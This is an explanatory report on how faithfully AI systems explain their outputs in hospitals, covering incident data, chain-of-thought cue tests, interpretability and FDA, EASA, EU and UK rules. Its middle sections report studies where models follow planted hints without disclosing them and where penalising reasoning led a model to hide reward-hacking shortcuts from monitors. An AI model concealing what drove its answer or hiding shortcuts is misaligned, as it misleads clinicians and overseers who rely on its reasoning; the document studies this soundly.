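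Public reports of AI incidents seldom contain enough information to identify a cause. Babic and colleagues analysed 943 reports about devices that use AI, filed with the FDA from 2010 to 2023. None gave the location of the event, and 32% lacked its date. Both reports classed as deaths concerned a blood glucose monitor, and in both the reporter had indicated no link between the device and the death. Fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports, which may reflect diligent reporting by their makers as much as poor products. Regulators elsewhere have similar trouble. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* found that device codes don't identify AI and that the detail in reports varies widely.

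It is hard to tell from a count of reports whether AI made a device less safe. In the roughly three years before TruDi included AI, the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Since AI was added, it has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, with at least 10 people injured between late 2021 and November 2025. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but the reports don't show how many operations used the device in each period, or whether the AI component produced the wrong position in any of them.

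Manufacturers can learn more because they have the data. Medtronic reviewed 16 reports that its AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses, and concluded that the device had missed only one. It attributed some of the others to problems with how data appeared on the screen. Like the HeartFlow case, these findings support looking beyond the model. But Medtronic declined to explain fully what went wrong in each incident, so outsiders can't check its conclusions.

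Researchers with access to clinical records have traced how AI advice affected patients' care. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a study of 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics, in which reviewers found actively harmful recommendations from a language model in 115 of 1,469 consultations. Clinicians' final notes contained 67 of these recommendations. The study therefore showed how often clinicians included harmful advice in their notes, but not how often it injured patients. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days and no serious adverse events that investigators judged to be related to the AI.

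None of these accounts describes anyone rerunning the same model version on the original inputs and changing one input at a time. The method is well developed for AI agents in simulated settings, but its value in hospital reviews is still unproven.

England's health safety investigator, HSSIB, may provide a fuller public example. In August 2026 it opened an investigation into software that listens to consultations and writes the notes, according to HTN's *Investigation launches into use of ambient voice technology in hospitals* (2026). On its page *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals*, HSSIB says it will apply an analysis framework developed for AI systems in general. It also warns there that routes for recognising and reporting AI incidents aren't yet mature enough to give confidence that anyone is identifying new risks. HSSIB expects to publish its report in summer 2027.

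## When the explanation is a language model's own written reasoning

A language model can give reasons for its answer in ordinary sentences. It generates these reasons the same way it generates the answer, by predicting one piece of text after another, and they may or may not describe what determined the answer. A feature attribution, by contrast, comes from a separate calculation based on the model's behaviour or internal workings.

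Reasons that a model writes after its answer can't have influenced that answer. Many recent models write their reasoning first, as a chain of thought, and the answer can then depend on that text as well as on the question. Agarwal and colleagues describe testing whether it does by cutting the reasoning off partway or inserting a mistake into it. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on the missing or incorrect steps.

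Suppose the ward is also trying out a language-model assistant. Patient C had a hip operation yesterday and is breathing fast. The nurse asks whether to call a doctor, and the assistant advises repeating the observations in an hour. It gives two reasons: the patient's temperature is normal, and pain could account for the fast breathing. Both are true. The record also contains a colleague's note, "probably anxiety", which the assistant doesn't mention. Patient C has pneumonia and is in septic shock by morning.

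### How the cue test works

The most common test of written reasoning looks for influences like that note:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Add a cue that favours a different answer, and ask again. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tell the model that most of its user's colleagues believe a particular wrong option is correct.
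3. Keep the cases in which the answer switches to the one the cue favours.
4. Count how often the written reasoning in those cases mentions the cue.

$$\text{mention rate}=\frac{\text{switched answers whose reasoning mentions the cue}}{\text{all switched answers}}$$

Some answers switch by chance, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Searching for keywords to count mentions of a cue can also mislead, because reasoning can mention a cue while checking an answer that the cue did not influence. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out this problem and uses another language model to judge the mentions instead.

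### Results on medical questions

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, then added a hint that named a wrong option as correct.

| Model | Chose the hinted wrong option | Fall in accuracy | Explanations that mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 points | Almost none |
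| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 points | Almost none |

Claude mentioned the hint far more often than the other two models but followed it about as often. The test was severe because a line that states the correct answer is close to an instruction. A colleague's tentative note might have less effect. The researchers used a keyword search, which can miss subtle mentions. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a hospital would buy today.

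In a second experiment, each reasoning step had to quote the part of the question it relied on. The researchers then blanked out one quoted passage at a time and asked the question again. The answer changed for only about 10% of the steps. The other 90% could still be true, because an exam question often contains several clues that each point to the diagnosis, like the sepsis alert with two sufficient reasons. This redundancy might also explain why *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* found that correct answers often had lower fidelity than incorrect ones, since an easy diagnosis can still be made after any single clue is removed.

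Afolabi and colleagues conclude that removing steps helped more often than it harmed. This is doubtful, because average accuracy fell by 1 to 5 points. They measured help only on questions that the model had first answered wrongly, and ChatGPT had answered only about eight wrongly.

How often a model's reasoning mentions a cue depends heavily on the type of cue. *MedOmni-45°* (Ji, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 1,804 medical questions with seven types of cue. GPT-4o's reasoning mentioned the cue in roughly 20% to 30% of cases, while the reasoning of QwQ-32B, an open model, mentioned it in up to 84%. (The paper's printed formula divides by all questions, but QwQ-32B resisted cues better than average, so 84% makes sense only as a share of switched answers.) Average rates were below 10% for cues in structured background material and for reminders of the model's own previous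 answer. Both could easily arise on a ward, where an assistant reads coded records and staff ask it about the same patient several times a night.

Decisions corrupted by misleading context are much harder to detect from a model's final response than from its full reasoning. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) added fabricated evidence or bare assertions to medical questions, then had a second language model look for the decisions this context had corrupted. It caught 78% from an open model's full reasoning, with a false-alarm rate of 5%, but at most 32% from any model's final response. The kind of context that misled the models most was also the kind they disclosed least often. Developers of the leading commercial models withhold the full reasoning, so a hospital may have only the final response to examine.

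### Missing reasons and false reasons

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* disputes the usual interpretation of these results, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This objection is reasonable because an incomplete explanation can still be accurate. But if the assistant presents Patient C's temperature and pain as the reasons for waiting, the nurse will assume that the advice would be the same without the colleague's note. If it wouldn't, the explanation is misleading as well as incomplete.

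*Walk the Talk?* (2025) tests for this by comparing the inputs that an explanation implies were influential with those that actually influenced the model's answer. In its example, GPT-3.5 was choosing between two job candidates and preferred the woman. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders, it still chose the woman 70% of the time. Its explanations kept citing age, traits and skills, and never mentioned gender.

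Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, offer the best evidence in favour of written reasons. They ask whether an explanation helps somebody predict the model's answer in a similar case. For example, a model assesses one patient for heart disease, and a predictor (another language model) must say what it will answer for a patient who differs only in age. The predictor tries with and without the explanation, and the score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

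$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

The gain is the share of prediction errors that an explanation removes, so a rise in accuracy from 75% to 82.5% is a gain of 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, some from heart disease, diabetes and breast cancer records, gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, which suggests they contain some information an outsider lacks. But 5% to 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer.

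These findings are compatible with the cue tests. Mayne and colleagues' cases contained no planted cues, so the explanations only had to describe how the model used ordinary facts such as age or blood sugar. Explanations may do that fairly well and still omit a stray note that affected the answer. The cue tests are the better guide for post-incident reviews, which often concern cases where something unusual got into the record.

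### How training changes written reasoning

Developers can make a model's reasoning look better without changing what drives its answers. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to score well in training without doing the task as intended. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

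Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more detail from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The 61% refers to the frequency of words associated with shortcuts. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the same period, so if the number of shortcuts rose equally, the number left unmentioned roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible, such words stayed about as frequent as before, so the penalty on the text is the likely cause. The result comes from one small run that was not part of any released model, but it fits an earlier finding. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that penalising "bad thoughts" led models to hide their intent while most of the misbehaviour continued.

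A hospital could make the same mistake. If clinicians complain that the assistant keeps writing "a colleague suspects anxiety", and the vendor trains the model to stop, the sentence may disappear while the colleague's note still influences the advice.

Training can also make a model's written reasoning more accurate. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, in *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, first taught a model to state when a cue had influenced it, then trained it on tasks that rewarded following cues to wrong answers. Afterward, 6% of its responses contained undetected shortcuts, compared with 88% for a model that skipped the first stage. The result is promising, but nobody knows whether it extends to influences that developers haven't thought of.

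Bedside use also favors short reasoning, because long reasoning takes time to generate. Lewis-Lim and colleagues used several methods to train three small models to reason more briefly. The explanations became less useful for predicting the model's answers in 11 of 15 settings, mainly because the answers became less consistent. The models still mostly mentioned cues, except when their reasoning was shortened very heavily.

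Their diabetes example shows that an explanation can become wrong with little change in its wording. One model originally answered yes for every patient with blood glucose in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the others, and its reasoning named glucose as the deciding factor. After training, it answered yes for 91% of samples in the diabetic range, about half of those in the prediabetic range and a quarter of those with normal glucose. The reasoning still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor, but the gain from reading it fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. Shortening the reasoning does not always have this effect, as another model's became 65% shorter and slightly more useful.

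### Reasoning, summaries and citations at the bedside

A clinical assistant can show three different things under a heading such as "Why this advice?"

| On the screen | What a clinician can check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The model's reasoning | Whether the stated facts match the patient | Whether those facts determined the answer |
| A summary of the reasoning | The same | Also, what the summary left out or altered |
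| Citations to records or guidelines | Whether the source exists, supports the statement and applies to this patient | Whether the model used the source, and what it didn't cite |

OpenAI suggests that a separate model could summarise or clean up reasoning before users see it. This avoids putting pressure on the reasoning, but adds another place for errors. Suppose an influential note appears in the reasoning 60% of the time and the summary keeps half of those mentions. The nurse would see the note mentioned 30% of the time. A hospital that tests the full reasoning must therefore also test the summary staff will read.

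Citations are different because a clinician can check them without knowing how the model reached its answer. Suppose the assistant advises calling the doctor about Patient A and cites a lactate result of 4 and a hospital guideline that requires a call for anything above 2. If the nurse opens both and they are right, the nurse has good reason to call, whatever led the model to that advice. Citations like these can be adequate at the bedside even if the fidelity of the written reasoning is poor or unknown.

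Accurate citations are much weaker support for advice to wait. The assistant could have cited Patient C's temperature and pain score correctly, and the nurse would have found both in the record. But waiting is safe only if nothing else is wrong, which those two citations can't show. The assistant would do better to list every danger sign in the ward's guideline with its latest entry, and to show where an entry is missing. Fast breathing would then appear on the list whether or not it had affected the model's advice.

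Vendors may describe cited reasoning as "faithful", which can mean either that it follows the clinical evidence or that it reflects what determined the model's answer. *FaithMed* (2026) trains medical models to ground their reasoning in clinical evidence, but a model can do this while something else determines its answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* similarly notes that checklists for grading AI reasoning verify what the text states, and that only an intervention can show whether the stated reasons caused the answer.

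### What a saved transcript can prove

The log of Patient C's case contains the nurse's question, the record as the assistant received it, the assistant's reasoning and its advice. The log is good evidence of what the nurse read, and it helps the team identify possible causes. It doesn't prove why the model advised waiting, because the reasoning is part of the output that the team has to explain. A long, detailed transcript doesn't prove more than a short one. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), adding a cue sharply reduced the number of reasoning steps that affected the answer, while the total number of steps stayed about the same.

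The team therefore needs an intervention test, with repeated runs because the model's output is randomly sampled. Suppose engineers run the case 20 times with the colleague's note and 20 times without it. The assistant advises waiting in 17 runs with the note and 4 without. The note raised the rate by 65 percentage points, from 20% to 85%, with a margin of error of about 24 points. An engineer who reran the original case only once would have had a 15% chance of getting the opposite advice, and might have wrongly concluded that the log was faulty.

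Even this large effect doesn't settle what happened on the night, since the assistant sometimes advises waiting without the note. If the note never makes that advice less likely, the share of "wait" answers that it accounts for is

$$\frac{0.85-0.20}{0.85}\approx 0.76$$

The team can report a probability of about three in four that the note was a cause of the advice, but it can't be certain. The same randomness limits every explanation of the model. Lewis-Lim and colleagues note that if a model gives its most common answer 60% of the time, nobody can predict its answer correctly more often than that, however good the explanation.

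Sometimes repeated runs confirm what the transcript suggests. In a medical coding example in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026), a small model never produced one diagnostic code in 20 runs without a cue, at any of three settings. When the user guessed that code, the model's reasoning kept returning to the guess, despite an instruction to conceal it. The code was also the correct one, so a team that checked only the answer would have seen nothing odd. (Zero in 20 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%.)

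Repeated runs can also locate an influence that the text never mentions. *Thought Branches* (2025) restarts the model from different points in its reasoning and compares the final answers. For Patient C, engineers could keep the first sentence of the reasoning and generate the rest 20 times, then keep the first two sentences, and so on. If the share of "wait" answers jumps after "the breathing has a benign explanation", they could test whether the model writes that sentence less often without the note.

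All this requires the same model under the same conditions. A vendor may replace the model behind a product, alter the hidden instructions that accompany each question, or update the guidelines that the assistant searches. A log that holds only the nurse's question and the answer records none of these changes. If the old version is gone, engineers can't prove what caused the advice about Patient C by rerunning the question on the new one. If the vendor stored only a summary of the reasoning, they can't restart the model partway through the original reasoning.

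### Tracing the model's internal computation

Some interpretability tools examine the calculations inside a model instead of its written reasoning. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic built a more readable stand-in for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its components, called features, often correspond to recognisable concepts. The researchers traced how features activated one another to produce an answer, then suppressed or boosted some of them in the original model to see whether the output changed as expected from the trace.

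In one of their cases, the prompt described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and abnormal liver tests, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model answered with visual disturbances. The trace showed features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt hadn't named, and suppressing those features changed the answer. For Patient C, a similar trace might show whether the note had activated features for anxiety, even though the written reasoning never used the word.

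The method gave its developers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of the computation. A prompt of a few dozen words could take hours of expert work, and a hospital record runs to thousands of words. Like other post hoc explanations, the trace can be wrong about the original model, so the suppression tests are essential. Since the method requires access to the model's internals, a review team would usually have to ask the vendor to run it. Forty reruns of Patient C's case would take less work and would answer the team's main question more directly.

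## What regulators require for each use

In the United States, software like the ward's sepsis alert counts as a medical device, partly because the nurse has too little time to check what the alert is based on. The European Union's AI law, the EU's aviation regulator and the UK's data protection regulator each divide the subject differently.

### The FDA's four criteria

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some clinical decision support from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA explains how it interprets that exclusion in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued on January 29. Software escapes device status only if it meets all four criteria:

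1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It gives a health professional recommendations without replacing or directing the professional's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

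The fourth criterion concerns explanations, and the FDA recommends that developers meet it by providing four kinds of information. The right-hand column shows how each kind applies to the ward's software.

| What the FDA recommends | What it would mean on the ward (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| The purpose, the intended users and the intended patients | Early warning of sepsis after surgery, for ward nurses and doctors |
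| The inputs the software needs, why they matter, and how good the data must be | A list that includes lactate and says what happens when there is no result |
| A plain-language account of how developers built and validated the algorithm | Which hospitals supplied the records, and how often alerts were right |
| Facts about this patient, including missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs | "No lactate result" beside Patient B's score |

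To avoid overloading the reader, developers should put the information that matters most to the decision first and make further detail available. The FDA also thinks clinicians benefit from seeing how the software applied its logic to their patient.

One of the FDA's examples shows how much explanation it expects when a decision isn't urgent. The software in the example suggests follow-up options after a yearly mammogram and was trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites. The FDA still considers it a device, because clinicians can't see which inputs it considers, how independent the test data were, or which key variables influenced its recommendation. This comes close to requiring a local explanation. But the FDA gives no way to test whether the model used the variables shown on the screen, so a developer might satisfy the FDA's recommendation with a panel as unfaithful as Patient A's.

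### Why urgent software fails the fourth criterion

The FDA does not consider software for "a critical, time-sensitive task or decision" to meet the fourth criterion, because the professional probably won't have time to review the basis of the recommendation. It also cites automation bias, which includes both relying too much on the software and failing to act because the software gave no prompt. The FDA says urgency makes this bias worse because it leaves too little time to consider other information.

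Several paired examples show the effect of urgency. The software on the left in each pair gives a single recommendation, so it would normally fail the third criterion. However, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

| The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules | The FDA continues to oversee as a device |
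|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Does the same, but predicts the risk within the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury or in another emergency |
| Estimates the risk of death and complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action |

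*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, lists all three examples on the right as failing the fourth criterion. The cardiovascular pair is the clearest because the two versions can use the same inputs. Their explanations could also be equally faithful, so a developer can't avoid device status for urgent software by improving its explanation panel.

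According to the same presentation, software that analyses a patient's information to detect sepsis or stroke and alert a professional is a device, because it fails the third and fourth criteria. The ward's software might also fail the first, because the officials class hourly heart rate and blood oxygen readings as a pattern, and the software may receive readings at least that often.

The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA hasn't explained when a decision is time-critical. The FDA's examples only partly clarify this. The agency says that software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily measurements supports time-critical decisions. Yet software that suggests intravenous fluids from a hospital patient's daily blood tests can avoid being classified as a device if it meets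 the fourth criterion. A doctor might also have an hour to check a 24-hour prediction. A hospital therefore can't derive a cutoff in minutes from the FDA's distinction.

The FDA's 2022 guidance dealt with urgency under the third criterion, which is about directing a professional's judgement. The 2026 version moves it to the fourth. Covington sees no change in the overall approach, but the move makes the reasoning clearer, because the FDA now objects to software for urgent decisions on the grounds that its user can't check it.

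In *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), another law firm, Cooley, objects that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 paper from an aerospace institute, and that physicians make urgent decisions throughout their work. The first point is fair, and the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues gave only mixed support for the idea that haste increases bias. But the FDA's conclusion doesn't depend on that idea, because a nurse with one minute can't examine how a model reached a score of 64, however sceptical she is.

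### What device status leaves open

The FDA can apply its device requirements to urgent software that is a device. These may include clearance or approval before sale, but device status alone doesn't prohibit the software. The four kinds of information in the guidance are ways to meet the fourth criterion, so the guidance doesn't require them for a sepsis alert that is already a device. The guidance doesn't cover which other requirements apply to such an alert.

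The FDA has described in detail what to explain to clinicians who have time to read, while for urgent software it relies on regulating the product. That priority is reasonable because explanations have seldom protected clinicians from wrong advice in experiments. It still leaves a gap if the product includes a panel of reasons for its alerts, because evidence that the alerts are accurate wouldn't reveal that Patient A's panel misdescribes the role of lactate.

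The guidance sets no numerical threshold for fidelity in any software, including software for urgent use. It also has no separate standard for explanations in a post-incident review.

### Aviation's two kinds of explainability

EASA's 2024 concept paper, the source of the recording objective for accident investigations, treats the two uses separately, dividing explainability according to who needs it. EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information", with suitable detail and timing, on how an AI application produces its results.

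| | Operational explainability | Development and post-operations explainability |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | Flight crew and air traffic controllers | Engineers, certification authorities, maintenance staff and safety investigators |
| Main purposes | Build trust, anticipate what the AI will do, and understand its decisions and actions | Establish causal links between inputs and outputs, find errors, bias and the model's limits, and support investigations |
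| Level of detail | Appropriate to the operation | A very detailed view of how the system works inside |

The nurse belongs in the middle column, and most of Patient B's review team belongs in the right-hand column. EASA groups investigators with engineers because both want to know what caused an output. Reviewers also need the operational explanation, because the night doctor acted on it.

For operational explanations, EASA uses five attributes. Applied to Patient A's panel, they separate its strengths from its fault:

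- **Understandability:** The nurse knows what "high lactate" means.
- **Relevance:** Lactate bears on whether the patient has sepsis.
- **Level of abstraction:** The panel gives a short list of clinical signs and leaves out the model's internal calculations.
- **Timeliness:** The panel arrives with the alert.
- **Validity:** The panel fails here, because it misstates the role of lactate.

Validity is the attribute closest to fidelity, and EASA sets no numerical limit for it. The list is useful because a developer who follows it cannot treat a quick, readable panel as sufficient.

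For development and post-operations, EASA asks the developer to first list everyone other than the end users who will need explanations, with their roles and expected expertise, and identify what each group needs. The developer then chooses methods to explain the model as a whole, a single output, or both. EASA says that current technology may not yet meet some of its objectives and that explanation methods are still being researched. It also considers explanations impractical without prior evidence that the developer trained and tested the model properly.

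Under the monitoring objectives, the system should indicate its confidence in each output and check whether its inputs and outputs stay within the limits for which the developer has established its performance. For inputs, it should check the distribution as well as the range. In Patient B's case, a range check would have found nothing, because one patient without a lactate result is normal on a surgical ward. A distribution check might have shown that results were missing unusually often for patients who had just changed wards, perhaps before anyone came to harm.

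EASA responded to the EU AI Act on November 10, 2025 by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in NPA 2025-07. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that EASA regards the main change as a single framework for all aviation sectors that includes explainability. A second proposal will connect the framework to existing aviation rules.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, open for comment until August 12. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge. It also extends the guidance to advanced automation, where the human user may be elsewhere or absent. According to a blog post, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the new issue keeps the division between operational and development explainability. If nobody is present to read an explanation during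 operation, explanations for engineers and investigators become more important.

### What carries over to hospitals

EASA regulates aviation, so none of this binds a hospital or a maker of medical software, but dividing explanations by reader also suits medicine. A hospital could ask its supplier for two explanations of each output, a short one for clinicians at the bedside and a long one for incident reviewers. It could judge the short one partly by when it arrives and the long one by whether it helps reviewers find causes.

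EASA's view of checking resembles the FDA's. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that an AI tool may need no formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on an output in safety-related work without that check, the tool should meet a standard that matches the risk. EASA also warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough, and advises authorities to ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal conditions. A ward could ask the same about a nurse handling several alerts at once.

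Other parts of aviation's approach transfer less easily to hospitals. Pilots train for particular aircraft, while a nurse may use many software products and move between wards. Official investigators examine air accidents with access to dedicated recorders, but a hospital review often depends on whatever data the supplier chose to store.

### The EU AI Act and medical devices

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The earlier date is for uses the Act lists as high-risk, which include evaluating emergency calls and sorting emergency patients by urgency. The later date is for AI in products that need an outside safety assessment under other EU laws. Most software that informs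 diagnosis or treatment needs such an assessment under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, so the later date would apply to the ward's alert.

Five duties in the Act, as legislators adopted it in 2024, bear on explanations and reviews.

| Duty | What the Act requires | How it applies to the ward's alert |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency (Article 13) | Enough transparency for the organisation using the system to interpret its output | The supplier must give the hospital usable information |
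| Human oversight (Article 14) | People must be able to interpret, disregard and override the output | Staff must be able to act against the score |
| Logging (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Automatic records of events, kept for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise | The records support a later review |
| Serious-incident reports (Article 73) | Normally within 15 days, or 10 after a death | Injuries go through the device reporting system instead |
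| Individual explanation (Article 86) | A clear account of the AI's role and the main elements of a decision | Probably doesn't apply, because the right covers only uses the Act lists |

The Act's transparency and oversight requirements mainly serve bedside decisions. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for measuring explainability in working AI systems, summarises the transparency requirement as transparency "sufficient" for interpreting outputs, but the Act doesn't say how to measure whether transparency is sufficient. Oversight must suit the risks and the context of use, so a decision made in a minute can be treated differently from one made over a day, but the Act doesn't state how the explanation should differ.

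The Act's logging rules are more useful for post-incident review. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) notes that AI incidents and near misses often become visible only when somebody analyses the logs. But the six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short. Patient B's team compared a full year of sepsis cases, and a hospital that deleted its logs after six months would have lost the logs for about half of those cases. The Act also gives more detail about logs for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, than for medical software. Logs for biometric systems must identify the people who verified a match, but no equally specific rule requires a hospital to record when a lactate result reached the model.

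A hospital can't wait for a finished explanation, because incident-reporting deadlines are short. For medical devices, the Act requires reports only of breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Injuries are reported under the Medical Device Regulation, which already applies. A manufacturer has 15 days to report most serious incidents, but 10 days after a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in a patient's health. If Patient B's septic shock counted as such a deterioration and the manufacturer learned of it the next morning, the 10-day deadline would pass before the review team first met, three weeks later.

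The manufacturer can send an incomplete first report and add to it later. Before informing the authority, the manufacturer may not investigate in a way that alters the device and could affect a later search for the cause. For software, this is a good reason to preserve the original version and run all tests on a copy.

The right to an individual explanation covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes harmed their health, safety or rights. It could cover emergency triage software, but probably not an ordinary sepsis alert on a surgical ward. Even where the right applies, the Act sets no test of whether the explanation matches the model. If a hospital copied the reasons from Patient B's panel into a letter, the patient would receive a clear but false explanation.

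Technical standards may eventually fill that gap. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* explains that the Act leaves technical methods largely to experts who write standards, and that using the standards is voluntary. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* argues that a legal requirement for robustness is workable only with documented tests and acceptance criteria. The same applies to explanations, for which a standard could specify the measure, the permitted changes to the inputs and the largest acceptable error.

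### Urgency in the UK's guidance

*Explaining Decisions Made with AI* (2020), written by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), with the Alan Turing Institute, lists urgency as one of five contextual factors, along with the domain, the impact on the person, the kind of data, and the audience. For an urgent decision, it recommends explaining what the decision means for the person and how safe and reliable the system is before explaining the model's reasoning.

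This advice is mainly about people affected by a decision, but it also supports showing the nurse how often alerts are correct before showing any list of reasons. The ICO's factors don't treat incident investigation as a separate use, although a hospital could include investigators under "audience".

The guidance is not a statutory code. The ICO placed it under review after the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025, so a hospital should check for a revised version before relying on the details. Hospitals in England have separate clinical safety documents. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) proposes adding evidence from AI explanations to these documents.

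### Which bodies separate the two uses

| Body or law | Treats urgent use differently? | Treats post-incident use separately? | Numerical limit on explanation error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance | Yes, urgent software fails the fourth criterion | No | No |
| EASA | Yes, through timeliness and level of abstraction | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act | Only through the general context of use | Partly, through logs and incident reports | No |
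| ICO | Yes, urgency is a contextual factor | No | No |

Only EASA fully distinguishes between explanations used while making a decision and those used to review an incident afterwards, and its paper has no legal force in hospitals. The FDA has the most precise rule about time, but uses it to decide which software to regulate, not how faithful an explanation must be.

*TRACE* reads the EU Act together with American, Canadian and Singaporean frameworks and concludes that accountability for AI must be "measurable, not merely asserted". That is a sensible aim, but it overstates current requirements. According to *TRACE*'s own summaries, Singapore asks for explainability in proportion to a decision's impact, and Canada requires agencies to explain automated administrative decisions to the people affected. Neither requirement, as summarized, includes a measure of whether the explanation is true.

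A numerical limit would help only if the regulator also specified the test. Patient A's lactate entry could pass or fail the same limit depending on how the tester removed the lactate result.

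## How to set and test a fidelity target for each use

A hospital that wants a numerical limit on explanation error has to set its own, because regulators and published frameworks do not specify one. Lago and colleagues state that their framework has no acceptance threshold and that one must be defined and justified for each application. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, a report by the UK's medical device regulator on a workshop in March 2025, describes a cancer-treatment tool called OncoFlow. Its developers wrote a plain statement of how it works, but the report gives no numerical fidelity target. Published thresholds for bedside use or incident review are hard to find, as are hospitals that report using one.

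Delegates at the workshop recommended that the MHRA consider separate explainability criteria for each user group. A hospital can likewise set a separate fidelity target for each group.

### Seven steps to a target

Two published methods cover part of the work. Beaudouin and colleagues start from the context, look at which technical methods are available, and then choose what to show and what to log. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, ask who needs the explanation, what it should explain and how to deliver it. They separate operators such as doctors, who decide in real time, from validators such as auditors. Neither method produces a limit that an explanation could fail, so a hospital has to add some steps:

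1. Name one decision and one reader. "The nurse decides whether to call the doctor about this alert" is narrow enough to test, but "clinicians understand the software" isn't.
2. Write down what the explanation claims, as a prediction that could turn out false.
3. List what could happen if the claim is false, and to whom.
4. Choose a measure that tests this claim, and specify how the tester will alter the record.
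5. Set the largest acceptable error, the time allowed and the confidence required.
6. Decide in advance what happens when an explanation fails.
7. Name an owner and a review date.

The second step, stating the explanation as a testable claim, is easy to skip. "Fast breathing, 9 points" isn't testable as written, because it could be a Shapley value or the effect of changing only the breathing rate. A nurse will probably take it to mean the score would be 9 points lower if the patient were breathing normally. The ward should ask a few nurses how they read the panel and then test that reading, even if the developer meant something else.

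The claim also determines what the tester compares the explanation with, which Meske and colleagues call the reference object. For the sepsis panel, the reference object is the model's own behaviour. If an AI assistant's explanation draws on guidelines and the patient's record, without claiming to describe a separate model, the reference object is those sources. Such an explanation needs its own target, and meeting that target would not show what drove the assistant's advice.

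### Two specifications for the sepsis alert

All the thresholds in this table are illustrative.

| | Bedside panel | Review of Patient B's case |
|---|---|---|
| Reader and decision | A nurse with about a minute: call the doctor, or repeat the observations later? | A review team with several weeks: why was there no alert, and what should change? |
| Claim | Each listed reason adds the stated points to this patient's score | The late lactate result accounts for the missing alert |
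| Harm if false | The nurse dismisses a true alert or trusts a false one | The hospital repairs the wrong thing and more patients come to harm |
| Measure | Reset each listed reason to normal, then all of them together, and compare the fall in the score with the points shown | Replay the recorded scores, then change each suspected cause alone and in combination |
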